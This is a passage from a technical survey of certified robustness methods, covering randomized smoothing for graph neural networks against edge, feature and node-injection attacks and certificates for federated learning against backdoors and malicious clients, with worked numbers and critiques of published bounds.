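Now suppose the attacker deletes $r$ edges instead. The noise would have deleted all of them from the clean graph anyway with probability $0.9^r$. In the worst case, the 1% of votes for other labels all come from those copies. Since every noisy copy of the attacked graph lacks these edges, the share of wrong votes grows from 0.01 to $0.01/0.9^r$. The condition is

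$$1-\frac{0.01}{0.9^{r}}>\tfrac12 ,$$

and it holds up to 37 deleted edges.

The two radii differ because the votes contain no information about graphs with the attacker's new edges. Noise that only deletes edges can never produce such a graph from the clean one, so the proof has to assume it is misclassified. If the attacker only deletes edges, the noise could also have produced every noisy copy from the clean graph, if only rarely, so a 99% share limits how many of these copies can be misclassified. A higher share therefore raises the deletion radius but not the addition radius. If 10,000 sampled votes all agree, the lower bound on the share is 0.9993, and the certificate covers 62 deletions but still only six additions.

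An operator may need the larger of the two radii, the one for deletions. Bojchevski and colleagues note that the observed graph may already contain edges that an attacker added. Deleting those edges would recover the clean graph, so a deletion radius of 37 guarantees the same prediction on the clean graph if the attacker added no more than 37 edges. This assumes that the attacker did not influence training.

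For nodes with few links, the certified label may depend only on the node's own features. Certifying $r$ added edges with deletion noise requires $p_-^r>\tfrac12$, so a node with $r$ links or fewer loses all of them in more than half of the noisy copies. If the noise does not change the features, a message-passing model gives the isolated node the same label every time, and that label wins the vote. At $p_-=0.9$ this applies to every node with up to six links, and the average node in Cora-ML has fewer than six. As with AGNNCert, running the model once without edges would give the same label with an unlimited radius.

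### Intercepting messages from rewritten nodes

Sparsity-aware smoothing measures an attack by the number of feature entries changed, so it offers little protection if an attacker rewrites all of a node's features. A paper in Cora-ML has 2,879 feature entries, and the average radii in the table above are below 20. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) uses the structure of graph networks to certify against attackers who can rewrite all the features of several nodes.

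A rewritten node can affect another node's prediction only if its message arrives. The noise deletes each edge with probability $p_d$ and hides each node's features with probability $p_a$, replacing them with a fixed vector that the model learns during training. If either happens on the way, the message is lost. A path with $\ell$ edges stays intact with probability $(1-p_d)^\ell$. Let $P_w$ be the set of paths from node $w$ to the target that are short enough for the network's layers. The probability that a message from $w$ gets through is at most

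$$\Delta_w=(1-p_a)\left[1-\prod_{q\in P_w}\left(1-(1-p_d)^{|q|}\right)\right],$$

where $|q|$ is the number of edges on path $q$. For several rewritten nodes, Scholten and colleagues take the nodes with the largest $\Delta_w$ and bound the probability that at least one message arrives by

$$\Delta=1-\prod_w(1-\Delta_w).$$

The prediction is safe if the winning label's share exceeds the runner-up's by more than $2\Delta$. The condition for random groups of clients is the same, except that here arriving messages take the place of groups that contain a malicious client.

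In one experiment on Cora-ML, $p_d$ was 0.31 and $p_a$ was 0.794. With these values, a message from a direct neighbour with no other path to the target has a 14% chance of arriving, and one from two steps away has a 10% chance. If the vote is unanimous, the certificate can therefore cover up to four such neighbours or six such nodes two steps away. Certificates that treat the model as a black box do not cover more attackers when they are farther from the target.

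The noise also hides the target's own features in 79% of copies, so the method can certify a node even if the attacker rewrites that node's features. AGNNCert cannot do this. Scholten and colleagues also tested a version that always shows the model the target's true features. This version gives a better balance of accuracy and robustness against distant attackers but removes the guarantee against changes to the target's own features. They used it in the experiment above, where a smoothed attention network classified 79% of test nodes correctly.

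Removing edges from the graph before prediction enlarges the certified radius because it leaves fewer paths. On Cora-ML, a standard method reduced the number of directed edges from 15,962 to 14,606 and improved certified robustness considerably, while accuracy stayed at 80%. The certificate then assumes that the attacker can change features only after the edges are removed.

The method needs far fewer samples than sparsity-aware smoothing. In a comparison on Cora-ML, about 2,000 noisy copies were enough and took 17 seconds, while sparsity-aware smoothing used a million copies and took up to 25 minutes. More samples soon stop helping because they only tighten the estimated vote share, and even a perfect vote can certify only so much. At $p_a=0.85$ without edge deletion, five rewritten nodes get at least one message through with probability 56%, so even a perfect vote cannot certify robustness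 to more than four rewritten nodes.

The certificate applies only when the graph structure is known, because an attacker who can add edges can also create new paths. Deleting edges at random gives some protection against injected nodes, but calculating that protection requires knowing how those nodes are connected.

Scholten and colleagues kept the test nodes out of the training graph because a graph-free classifier can otherwise learn to reproduce the graph model's labels for exactly those nodes. It then looks accurate and perfectly robust, but it may do much worse on nodes it has not seen. The same problem affects other evaluations.

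### Adding noise to only some of the nodes

An attacker may control a few nodes but change only part of their features, for example by deleting some of the words in a profile. Defending against this attack by hiding whole nodes removes more information than necessary, and adding noise to every node alters many that the attacker does not control. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt et al., 2023) instead selects each node with probability $p$, adds noise only to the selected nodes, and gives the model a marker showing which nodes were selected.

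If the attacker controls $r$ nodes, the noise selects all of them with probability $p^r$. The proof treats every other copy as lost. Write $\Delta=1-p^r$ for the share of lost copies and $p_A$ for the winning share. In the worst case, all the lost copies had voted for the winner, so the winner's share among the remaining copies is

$$\frac{p_A-\Delta}{1-\Delta}.$$

An ordinary certificate for the noise on the selected nodes turns this into a lower bound that holds under attack. Multiplying that bound by $1-\Delta$ gives a lower bound on the winner's share of all votes, which must exceed one half. Any existing certificate for noise added independently to each entry can serve as the ordinary certificate.

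Suppose the noise selects each node with probability 0.81 and deletes 90% of the words of each selected node. With a winning share of 99% and one attacked node, $\Delta$ is 0.19 and the winning share among the remaining copies is 98.8%. The certificate covers 32 deleted words. Adding the same noise to every node would cover 37 deleted words, spread over any number of nodes, but selection lets 19% of the nodes in each copy keep all their words.

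Scholten and colleagues tested this idea on Cora-ML with an attention network, 10,000 noisy copies and an error rate of 0.01. Without smoothing, the network's accuracy was 80%. In the main comparison, the attacker could delete up to 40 words from one node. Adding noise to all nodes gave high clean accuracy but low certified accuracy, while hiding whole nodes gave low clean accuracy but high certified accuracy. Selecting nodes first gave better combinations of the two, with $p=0.81$ among the best settings. This advantage was greatest when the attacker controlled few nodes but could change many of their features.

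### Removing injected nodes

Deletion noise can also protect against injected nodes if it is likely to delete all their links. Suppose an attacker injects $\rho$ nodes with at most $\tau$ links each. If the noise deletes only edges, all the new links disappear with probability $p_e^{\rho\tau}$. At $p_e=0.9$ and five links per node, this is 59% for one injected node and 35% for two. No certificate of this kind is possible once the probability falls to one half, so noise at this level cannot certify against two such nodes.

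Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, therefore delete whole nodes as well, with probability $p_n$, which removes all the links of a deleted node at once. A link from an injected node disappears if the noise deletes that node, the link itself or the node at the other end. They put the probability that all the new links disappear at

$$\tilde p=\left(p_n+(1-p_n)(p_e+p_n-p_ep_n)^{\tau}\right)^{\rho}$$

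and certify a prediction if

$$\tilde p\,(p_A-p_B+1)>1,$$

where $p_A$ is a lower bound on the winner's share and $p_B$ an upper bound on the runner-up's. At $p_e=0.8$ and $p_n=0.9$, $\tilde p$ is still above one half for 71 injected nodes with five links each.

For attacks on a trained model, Lai and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of the graph. To certify against poisoning, they trained a separate GCN on each noisy copy and combined the models' predictions by vote, which limited them to 1,000 copies. Isolated nodes must not influence training, so both variants of the method ignore them during training. The "include" variant still counts the models' predictions for isolated nodes. The "exclude" variant leaves these predictions out of the vote, because a model that never trained on isolated nodes may classify them poorly.

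The table gives accuracy on Cora-ML in percent, with at most five links per injected node. The error rate is 0.01, and the figures are the best across the noise levels tested. Bagging here samples nodes instead of whole graphs.

| Attack | Method | No injected nodes | 3 nodes | 5 nodes | 10 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a trained model | Deleting edges only | 80.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| On a trained model | Deleting edges and nodes | 73.5 | 73.0 | 73.0 | 72.9 |
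| Poisoning | Deleting edges only | 83.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Poisoning | Bagging | 74.4 | 35.4 | 16.3 | 0.0 |
| Poisoning | Edges and nodes, include | 77.0 | 48.0 | 42.8 | 35.1 |
| Poisoning | Edges and nodes, exclude | 81.9 | 66.6 | 58.7 | 55.4 |

The graph contributes almost nothing to the impressive results in the second row. Lai and colleagues obtained useful radii with $p_n$ above 0.7. At that setting, the noise isolates the node being classified, like any other node, in more than 70% of the copies, so the label that the model gives it from its own features always wins the vote. Classifying every node without its edges would give the same labels in one pass. This also explains why certified accuracy barely falls between three and ten nodes. The smoothed model has an advantage over an ordinary graph-free classifier only if training on the graph improved how it uses the features.

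The "exclude" variant avoids this weakness, because isolated nodes don't vote, but its certificate appears to have a gap. The formula for $\tilde p$ includes copies in which a new link disappears because the noise deleted the node being classified, and those copies don't count in the vote. For example, an attacker could inject ten nodes and link each of them to a paper that already has ten links. Lai and colleagues used $p_e=0.1$ and $p_n=0.9$ for this variant. At that noise level, each new link survives with probability $0.1\times0.9$, or 9%, when the noise keeps the paper, as it does in every copy that votes. At least one new link is then present in about 72% of the votes, enough for a worst-case model to change the result. The published condition still certifies the paper if its clean vote is unanimous. The last row of the table may therefore overstate what the method guarantees.

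The poisoning figures are not high, even if one accepts them as reported. Injected nodes without labels cannot affect the graph-free baseline of Gosch and colleagues, which reached 74.0% on Cora-ML, though on a different split of the data. More noise also lowers accuracy. In the "include" variant with $p_n=0.9$ and $p_e=0.8$, accuracy without an attack was only 57.1%. Lowering the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.1 raised it to 81.4%, but then no prediction had a certificate against ten injected nodes.

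### Repairing the noisy graph before classification

Protection against added edges requires a larger $p_+$, and at $p_+=0.1$ the accuracy of a smoothed classifier falls below 50% even without an attack. *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds two steps to reduce this loss. The first repairs each noisy graph by removing edges between nodes with dissimilar features and adding edges between nodes with similar ones. The simplest version measures similarity by the overlap between two nodes' features, and two others learn which nodes are likely to share an edge. The similarities only have to be computed once because they depend only on features, which the attacker cannot change here.

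The repair step does not affect the proof, because a smoothing certificate holds for any base model, and the repair step and the graph network together form a base model. The other addition is a filter that leaves out votes in which the model has low confidence. Lai and colleagues prove a new certificate that allows any filter, as long as its decision depends only on the noisy graph.

On CiteSeer, with up to 20 added edges, ordinary smoothing had an accuracy of 14.7% with and without the attack. This is below the 16.7% expected from random guessing among CiteSeer's six classes. Repairing the graph raised clean accuracy to 70.9%, and repair and filtering together raised certified accuracy to 72.6%. The extra steps increased the running time by less than 1%. They also help when a hash divides the graph into parts. On Cora-ML, repairing the parts improved GNNCert's clean accuracy by 12.7% and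 its certified accuracy by 13.9%.

These results solve the problem of low accuracy, but it is less clear that they preserve the benefit of the graph. On a different split of CiteSeer, the graph-free baseline of Gosch and colleagues reached 70.4% accuracy. The repaired edges also come partly from the features, so, as with ST-GPA, showing what the graph contributes would require a comparison without any real edges.

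### The cost of the noisy copies

The number of passes through the network that a certificate needs depends on where the noise is added. When noise is added to the whole graph, one pass labels every node, so all the nodes can share the same noisy copies of the graph. With a million copies, Bojchevski and colleagues certified all the test nodes of Cora-ML in under 25 minutes, or about half a second per node. Wang and colleagues add noise only to the links of the node being classified, so each node needs its own 10,000 to 50,000 passes. In graph classification, each graph also needs its own noisy copies.

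Poisoning certificates take far more computation because each noisy copy requires its own training run. The worst-case calculation that follows the vote takes a fraction of a second. The copies are independent, so a defender with enough hardware can process them in parallel, but an operator who classifies new nodes all day has to run thousands of passes each time the graph changes.

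## Adding noise during federated training

A server can add noise to the global model while clients train it, although it cannot make malicious clients add noise to their data. The trained model is then drawn from a probability distribution. Suppose it has an 80% probability of labeling an image "ship" and a 20% probability of labeling it "truck". If malicious clients can change the probability of any set of models by at most ten percentage points, "ship" keeps at least 70% and "truck" gets at most 30%, so the majority label stays the same. Such a certificate needs a limit on how far the attacker can shift the distribution of trained models and a calculation of how large a shift would leave the majority label unchanged.

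### Clipping the model and adding noise in every round

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, use this idea to certify federated models against backdoors. In each round the server averages the clients' updates as usual, which gives the parameters $w_t$. It shrinks $w_t$ to length $\rho_t$ if it is longer than that, and then adds Gaussian noise to every parameter:

$$\tilde w_t=\frac{w_t}{\max(1,\lVert w_t\rVert_2/\rho_t)}+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \varepsilon_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_t^2I).$$

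The clients start the next round from $\tilde w_t$. After the last round, the server clips the model once more, makes 1,000 noisy copies of it and classifies each test input by a vote over the copies' predictions. The clients train as they would without the defence, and the server trains a single model instead of one per group. The server uses the same copies for all test inputs, whereas smoothing the inputs requires fresh noise for each one.

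Xie and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to allow for sampling error, subtracting $\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)/(2M)}$ from the winner's share of the $M$ votes and adding the same amount to the runner-up's. With 1,000 copies and $\alpha=0.001$, this margin is 5.9 percentage points, so they treat even a unanimous vote as 94% to 6%.

### How far a poisoned model can drift

The proof compares the real training run with a hypothetical run on clean data. The two are identical until round $t_{\text{adv}}$, when $R$ malicious clients in the real run train on images that contain a trigger. Malicious client $i$ puts a trigger of length $\lVert\delta_i\rVert$ into a share $b_i$ of each batch, takes $\tau_i$ steps of size $\eta_i$ and multiplies its update by $\gamma_i$. Its update has weight $p_i$ in the average. All clients are honest from the next round on.

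Let $L$ be an upper bound on how fast the gradient for a training example changes as the example changes. The triggers then change the gradient of a batch by at most $b_iL\lVert\delta_i\rVert$. If the loss is convex and the steps are small enough, the client's model is at most $2\tau_i\eta_ib_iL\lVert\delta_i\rVert$ away from the model that clean data would have produced. Scaling and averaging multiply this distance by $\gamma_ip_i$.

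The server's noise makes the poisoned model harder to tell from the clean one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different two distributions are. It is zero if they are identical, and for two Gaussian clouds of equal width $\sigma$ whose centres lie $d$ apart it is $d^2/2\sigma^2$. Inserting the distance gives the bound

$$D_{\text{KL}}\le\frac{2R\sum_{i=1}^{R}\left(p_i\gamma_i\tau_i\eta_ib_iL\lVert\delta_i\rVert\right)^2}{\sigma_{t_{\text{adv}}}^2}\;\prod_{t=t_{\text{adv}}+1}^{T}\left(2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho_t}{\sigma_t}\right)-1\right).$$

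The product on the right accounts for the honest rounds after the attack. Each round applies the same random procedure to both models, which cannot make their distributions easier to tell apart. Clipping also brings the models within $2\rho_t$ of each other, so adding noise makes their distributions overlap and shrinks the divergence by at least the factor in brackets.

### From drift to a certified trigger size

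Let $p_A$ be the lower bound on the winner's share of the votes and $p_B$ the upper bound on the runner-up's. The attack can change the prediction only if the clean model's votes would have been tied or gone the other way. Xie and colleagues prove that this takes a divergence of at least

$$-\log\left(1-\left(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B}\right)^2\right).$$

For shares of 0.9 and 0.1 the threshold is about 0.51, which is also the KL divergence between an even vote and a 90–10 vote. If all malicious clients use triggers of the same length, the prediction holds for every trigger shorter than

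$$\sqrt{\frac{-\log\left(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\right)\,\sigma_{t_{\text{adv}}}^2}{2RL^2\sum_i(p_i\gamma_i\tau_i\eta_ib_i)^2\,\prod_t\left(2\Phi(\rho_t/\sigma_t)-1\right)}}.$$

In the default attack on MNIST, one of 20 clients is malicious, puts the trigger into 5 of every 100 images, takes 30 steps of size 0.001 and scales its update by 10. With $\sigma=0.01$ and a clipping length of 3 in the attacked round, a 90–10 vote gives a certified trigger length of about 1.6. The triggers in the experiments had length 0.1, well below this. But the attacker chooses most of the numbers in the formula. Putting the trigger into all 100 images reduces the certified length to 0.08, and also scaling the update by 100 reduces it to 0.008.

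### Experiments with logistic regression

Xie and colleagues tested CRFL on MNIST, EMNIST, and 1.8 million loan records from Lending Club. EMNIST adds handwritten letters to the digits, for a total of 47 classes. In the Lending Club data, each client held the loans of one US state. Every test used multi-class logistic regression, a single linear layer with a convex loss.

More noise during training allowed larger triggers to be certified but lowered accuracy, while the noise on the final copies reduced it only slightly. The certified length shrank when there were more attackers, or when they poisoned more of each batch or scaled their updates further. It grew with the total number of clients, because each one then has less weight in the average. Longer training made the votes clearer, which raised certified accuracy, but it did not increase the maximum certified length.

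The results were similar for test images that contained the trigger. The guarantee is that the poisoned model gives such an image the same label as the clean model would. The trigger itself could still make the clean model mislabel the image, though a small trigger rarely does.

Certified lengths were also much larger when the server used RFA, an aggregation rule that gives outlying updates less weight. Xie and colleagues conclude that RFA is more robust than plain averaging and suggest using certified lengths to compare aggregation rules. However, their proof cancels the honest updates between the two trainings, which works only if every client has the same weight in both. RFA computes the weights from the updates, so a malicious update can also change honest clients' weights, and the proof would need an extra step to cover this.

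### What the trigger certificate assumes

Neural networks do not have a convex loss, so the proof does not apply to them. Even if it did, the defender would need a value for $L$, and computing one efficiently for a general network is an open problem.

All the malicious clients also attack in the same single round. Xie and colleagues outline how to repeat the analysis for attacks at regular intervals, but they computed certificates for only one attack. In the imaginary clean training, the same clients still multiply their honest updates by $\gamma_i$. Because the certificate compares the poisoned model with one that already contains these scaled updates, it does not cover the damage from scaling alone.

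A backdoor normally requires wrong labels as well as a trigger, and the attackers in the experiments relabel their images. The theorem accounts for this by including the label change in $\delta_i$. But the published figures use $L=\sqrt{2+2\rho+\rho^2}$, which is valid only if the labels stay the same, so they cover only the trigger. The derivation of this value also assumes that each input vector has a length of at most 1, but a 784-pixel image with every pixel scaled to between 0 and 1 can have a length of up to 28. If the images were not scaled further, the published figures for MNIST and EMNIST are too large.

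Cao and colleagues object to the budget because a malicious client can change its data as much as it likes. When they measured robustness by the number of malicious clients, CRFL's certified accuracy was zero against a single one on all five of their datasets, although its accuracy without malicious clients was higher than FLCert's. The zero follows from the proof, not from a successful attack. Clipping the model limits what such a client can achieve, but the limit is far too loose. With a clipping length of 3, the poisoned and clean models can be up to 6 apart, which at $\sigma=0.01$ is a divergence of 180,000, whereas a unanimous vote of 1,000 copies withstands a divergence of only 0.75.

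### Why honest rounds after the attack barely count

The factor $2\Phi(\rho/\sigma)-1$ is always below 1, so in principle the product approaches zero with enough honest rounds and the certified trigger length grows without limit. In the MNIST experiments, however, $\rho/\sigma$ was about 300, so the factor differed from 1 by less than $10^{-19000}$. Xie and colleagues attribute the lack of any gain from continued training to numerical rounding, but even with exact arithmetic the gain would be negligible after any feasible number of rounds.

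A smaller $\rho/\sigma$ would increase the certified length. At a ratio of 3, the factor is 0.997, and 100 honest rounds increase the length by about 15%. At a ratio of 2, they increase it tenfold. But $\rho$ limits the length of the whole parameter vector, while $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each parameter. The logistic regression for MNIST has 7,850 parameters, so the noise vector is about $89\sigma$ long. At a ratio of 2, that is about 44 times the maximum length of the parameter vector, so each round of noise would erase almost everything the clients had learned.

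In practice, honest training repairs a poisoned model. When Xie and colleagues attacked in round 20, 40 or 60, the distance between the poisoned and clean models shrank over later rounds. The proof can't account for this recovery because it assumes that the two models differ as much as clipping permits.

The theorem also does not match the vote, because its bound describes the distribution of models over the noise of all rounds, while the 1,000 copies differ only in the noise added at the end. Sampling the full distribution would require repeating the training. For a convex loss, one can avoid this by giving up the contraction factor, which barely weakens the bound because the factor is practically 1. If the trainings with and without the attack use the same random noise, neither the gradient steps nor the clipping can push the two models further apart, so they end no further apart than they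 were after the attacked round.

### Certificates from differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much the result of a computation can reveal about any one person's data by limiting how much that person can influence the result. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses this limit on influence to certify robustness against a bounded number of malicious clients.

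Let $\mathcal M(D)$ be the random model that results from training on the data of all users $D$. Training has user-level $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for any $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one user and for every set $E$ of possible models,

$$\mathbb P[\mathcal M(D)\in E]\le e^{\epsilon}\,\mathbb P[\mathcal M(D')\in E]+\delta.$$

Small values mean strong privacy. At $\epsilon=0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, one user can make no outcome more than about 10.5% likelier. If $D$ and $D'$ differ in $k$ users, applying the inequality $k$ times gives group privacy, with $k\epsilon$ in place of $\epsilon$ and

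$$\delta_k=\frac{e^{k\epsilon}-1}{e^{\epsilon}-1}\,\delta$$

in place of $\delta$.

The usual way to train privately is to clip each client's update instead of the whole model. In each round, the server picks $m$ clients at random, shrinks any update longer than $S$ to length $S$, sums the updates, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma S$, and divides by $m$. Standard formulas convert the noise level, the share of clients per round and the number of rounds into the privacy parameters $\epsilon$ and $\delta$.

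A malicious client that multiplies its update by 100 gains little, because the server clips the result. The guarantee holds for any vector the client sends, in any number of rounds, and for any loss function, so it covers neural networks and avoids all the assumptions that restrict CRFL. However, it requires the server to clip updates and add noise honestly.

### The number of malicious users

Let $F_A$ be the model's confidence in the winning label, averaged over all random outcomes of training, and $F_B$ the average confidence in the runner-up. Confidences lie between 0 and 1, so the privacy inequality also holds for their averages. If $k$ users turn malicious, the winner's average is still at least $e^{-k\epsilon}(F_A-\delta_k)$, and the runner-up's is at most $e^{k\epsilon}F_B+\delta_k$. The prediction is safe if the first number is larger than the second:

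$$F_A>e^{2k\epsilon}F_B+(1+e^{k\epsilon})\,\delta_k .$$

Inserting $\delta_k$ and solving for $k$ shows that the prediction withstands every $k$ below

$$K=\frac{1}{2\epsilon}\log\frac{F_A(e^{\epsilon}-1)+\delta}{F_B(e^{\epsilon}-1)+\delta}.$$

If $\delta$ is negligible, $K$ is $\log(F_A/F_B)/(2\epsilon)$. With $\epsilon=0.5$ and confidences of 0.9 and 0.05, $K$ is 2.9, which certifies robustness against two malicious users. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and confidences of only 0.5 and 0.1, $K$ is 8.05, which certifies robustness against eight.

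These numbers depend on what counts as a one-user difference between two sets of users. Noise of size $\sigma S$ suits adding or removing one clipped update, which changes the sum by at most $S$. A user who turns malicious replaces an honest update with a hostile one, which can change the sum by up to $2S$. Xie and colleagues count this replacement as one difference. If it should count as two, a removal and an addition, the certified numbers fall by about half.

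### Why more privacy helps and then hurts

For fixed confidences, a smaller $\epsilon$ gives a larger $K$. But reducing $\epsilon$ requires more training noise, which makes the models less accurate and brings $F_A$ and $F_B$ closer. In the two examples, the ratio $F_A/F_B$ drops from 18 to 5, but the certificate still improves because $\epsilon$ drops by a larger factor than the logarithm of the ratio. If the noise is so strong that predictions are random, the ratio is 1 and $K$ is zero.

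With too little privacy, $K$ is small however good the model is. For example, with the $\delta=0.0029$ that Xie and colleagues used for 200 users, $K$ cannot exceed 4.5 at $\epsilon=0.63$, even if every model assigns probability 1 to the right label. The best privacy level lies between the extremes and depends on the dataset, so the defender has to search for it.

The certificate depends on the training algorithm only through $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and the confidences, so algorithms are easy to compare. Xie and colleagues tested four ways of clipping updates. Clipping the whole update at a fixed length certified robustness against the largest number of malicious users on MNIST, while clipping at the median length of the clients' updates worked better on CIFAR-10 and on tweets. More exact privacy accounting also improves the certificate without changing the model. In a related algorithm that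 protects single training examples, the earlier analysis had ignored the random choice of clients. Including this choice cut $\epsilon$ after 200 rounds from 2.70 to 0.87 when 10 of 30 clients took part in each round.

### Estimating the average over training runs

$F_A$ and $F_B$ are averages over all possible outcomes of training, and nobody can compute them exactly for a neural network. Xie and colleagues estimate them by repeating the whole federated training up to 1,000 times and averaging the models' confidences. The runs are independent, so they can happen in parallel, but in a real system the clients would have to take part in all of them. When clients are split into separate groups, each client takes part in only one run.

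The main results use these averages without allowing for sampling error. A second set of results applies Hoeffding's inequality at 99% confidence, which shifts each average by 4.8 percentage points when there are 1,000 models. On MNIST at $\epsilon=0.63$, this correction reduces the maximum number of malicious users that any prediction can be certified against from four to two. If each model output a single class instead of its confidence, the defender could use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which would raise that maximum to three.

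Repeating the training also weakens privacy. Each run reveals something about the same users, and by simple addition 1,000 runs at $\epsilon=0.63$ have a total $\epsilon$ of 630, which offers practically no protection. The robustness certificate is still valid because it depends only on the $\epsilon$ of a single run. But a defender who also wants privacy has to train fewer models and accept a less reliable estimate. On CIFAR-10, for example, Xie and colleagues certified robustness against up to four malicious users with a total $\epsilon$ of about 10, but at a confidence level of only 80%.

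### Certified numbers for images and tweets

The main experiments use only two classes per dataset. The table shows the values of $\epsilon$ that worked best.

| Dataset | Users | Users per round | Best $\epsilon$ for the largest certified number | Best $\epsilon$ against two malicious users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 0 and 1 | 200 | 20 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| CIFAR-10, airplanes and birds | 200 | 40 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
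| Sent140, positive and negative tweets | 805 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

On the easy task of telling a zero from a one in MNIST, the models had an accuracy of 97% at $\epsilon=0.63$, and the largest certified number of malicious users was about four. Xie and colleagues also report about five at $\epsilon=0.4$. Both figures are no more than 2.5% of the users. By comparison, FLCert certified 81% of images of all ten digits with 10% of the clients malicious. For CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues first trained the model without privacy on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs, because private training from scratch gives poor accuracy.

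The certified numbers fell when users held different kinds of data, because private training then loses more accuracy, which narrows the gap between $F_A$ and $F_B$. The best $\epsilon$ on MNIST also changed, from 0.62 with evenly mixed data to 0.28 and 0.41 with two more uneven distributions. A value tuned on evenly mixed data may therefore be a poor choice for real users.

### Limiting the attacker's average success

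Privacy also gives a guarantee of a different kind, which Xie and colleagues call certified attack inefficacy. Let $C(\theta)$ measure how far the model $\theta$ is from what the attacker wants, for instance the share of images with a trigger that it does not assign to the attacker's label. Let $J(D)$ be the average of $C$ over the randomness of training on $D$. If $C$ lies between 0 and $\bar C$, then with $k$ malicious users

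$$J(D')\ge e^{-k\epsilon}\left(J(D)-\delta_k\bar C\right),$$

where $\delta_k$ is the same as in group privacy.

Suppose a backdoor fails on 98% of the images when all users are honest. With $\epsilon=0.5$, a negligible $\delta$ and two malicious users, it must still fail on at least 36% of the images on average.

This bound applies to an average, so it does not show that the attack fails on any particular image, but it declines gradually with the number of attackers instead of ending at a fixed radius. It also implies that reducing $J$ to a fraction $1/\tau$ of its clean value takes at least $\log\tau/\epsilon$ attackers when $\delta$ is negligible. For example, reducing $J$ to a tenth of its clean value takes at least five attackers at $\epsilon=0.5$ and at least 24 at $\epsilon=0.1$.

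Unlike the certificate for single predictions, this bound always improved with stronger privacy in the experiments, because noise hardly reduces $J(D)$. A model that has learned little about digits hasn't learned the attacker's trigger either, so a high bound does not mean that the model is useful.

The choice of $C$ also affects whether the guarantee protects any images. Xie and colleagues use the model's loss with respect to the attacker's label, with $\bar C=0.5$ on MNIST. At $\epsilon=0.5$, two malicious users could reduce the guaranteed loss to 0.18 or less. If the loss is cross-entropy, as is usual for classification, a model that assigns 83% confidence to the attacker's label on every image has a loss of about 0.18. A positive lower bound on the loss may therefore protect no images, while a positive lower bound on the share of failed attacks would protect at least one.

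### Counting poisoned examples instead of users

If the clients are a few hospitals or banks, an attacker may control some records at one of them but not its software. Xie and colleagues treat this case with instance-level privacy, where $D$ and $D'$ differ in a single training example. Each client clips the gradient of every example and adds noise itself, and the global model's $\epsilon$ is the largest $\epsilon$ among the clients. The formula for $K$ stays the same, but $K$ is now a number of poisoned examples.

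This only works if the attacker's own client adds the prescribed noise. That is plausible when the clients run a fixed program that the attacker cannot modify, but it excludes the usual threat in federated learning, a client that can send arbitrary updates. The certificates also cover only small attacks. With ten clients on MNIST and $\epsilon$ near 0.4, the certificate covered up to about 12 poisoned images. User-level privacy at the same $\epsilon$ covered about five users, each of whom could poison all of their images.

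### A tighter calculation with f-divergences

The KL divergence and the privacy inequality can both be expressed using $f$-divergences. An $f$-divergence between two distributions is the average of $f(u)$ over the second distribution, where $u$ is the ratio of the first density to the second at each point and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Choosing $f(u)=u\log u$ gives the KL divergence. Choosing $f(u)=\max(u-\beta,0)-\max(1-\beta,0)$ gives the hockey-stick divergence of order $\beta$, and $(\epsilon,\delta)$-privacy means that the hockey-stick divergence of order $e^\epsilon$ is at most $\delta$.

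Rose and Oprea build their certificates on earlier work by Dvijotham and colleagues, which turns limits on such divergences into a small optimisation problem. The problem is to find the worst vote shares that the limits allow, given the observed shares. If the original winner still leads with those worst shares, the prediction is safe. Limits on more divergences rule out more bad cases, and the hockey-stick divergences together provide enough information for a tight certificate.

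Using a single divergence certifies a smaller radius than necessary. For a 90–10 vote over models with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, CRFL's KL threshold of 0.51 covers a parameter drift of $1.01\sigma$. The hockey-stick divergence of order 1, or total variation, covers $1.05\sigma$. Using hockey-stick divergences of all orders covers $1.28\sigma$, which matches the formula of Cohen and colleagues for noise on inputs. A tighter calculation could therefore increase the size of the triggers CRFL certifies against by about a quarter without changing the training.

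Rose and Oprea developed their framework for models trained on noisy random samples of a single training set. Its main benefit is that it takes account of both kinds of randomness. Suppose 1% of the training examples are poisoned and each model trains on 100 random examples. About 63% of the models then see at least one poisoned example. Ordinary bagging counts all of these models as lost and cannot certify anything. If the attacker can change each example by at most $\varepsilon_f$ and the noise has width $\sigma$, a model with $s$ poisoned examples is only partly lost, and the total variation is at most

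$$\sum_{s=0}^{100}\mathbb P(s)\left(2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon_f\sqrt s}{2\sigma}\right)-1\right),$$

where $\mathbb P(s)$ is the probability of drawing $s$ poisoned examples. For $\varepsilon_f=\sigma$ this is 0.29, so any label with more than 79% of the votes is certified.

Rose and Oprea's framework can certify against much more poisoning than RAB, an earlier defence that adds noise to the whole training set. On images of the digits 1 and 7, with small changes to both the training images and the test image and no changes to labels, the framework kept certified accuracy above 45% with 2% of the training set poisoned, while RAB had no useful certificates beyond 0.5%. The framework also reproduces the certificates of plain bagging and of BagFlip, which combines bagging with random flips of features and labels. It is more general than these two methods, but its certificates are no tighter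 than theirs.

The gain nearly disappears when the attacker can make large changes. On MNIST, the certificate was much better than bagging's when each image could change by a length of 1, but almost the same at a length of 2. Adding noise to labels helped only when there were two classes. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it required training 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

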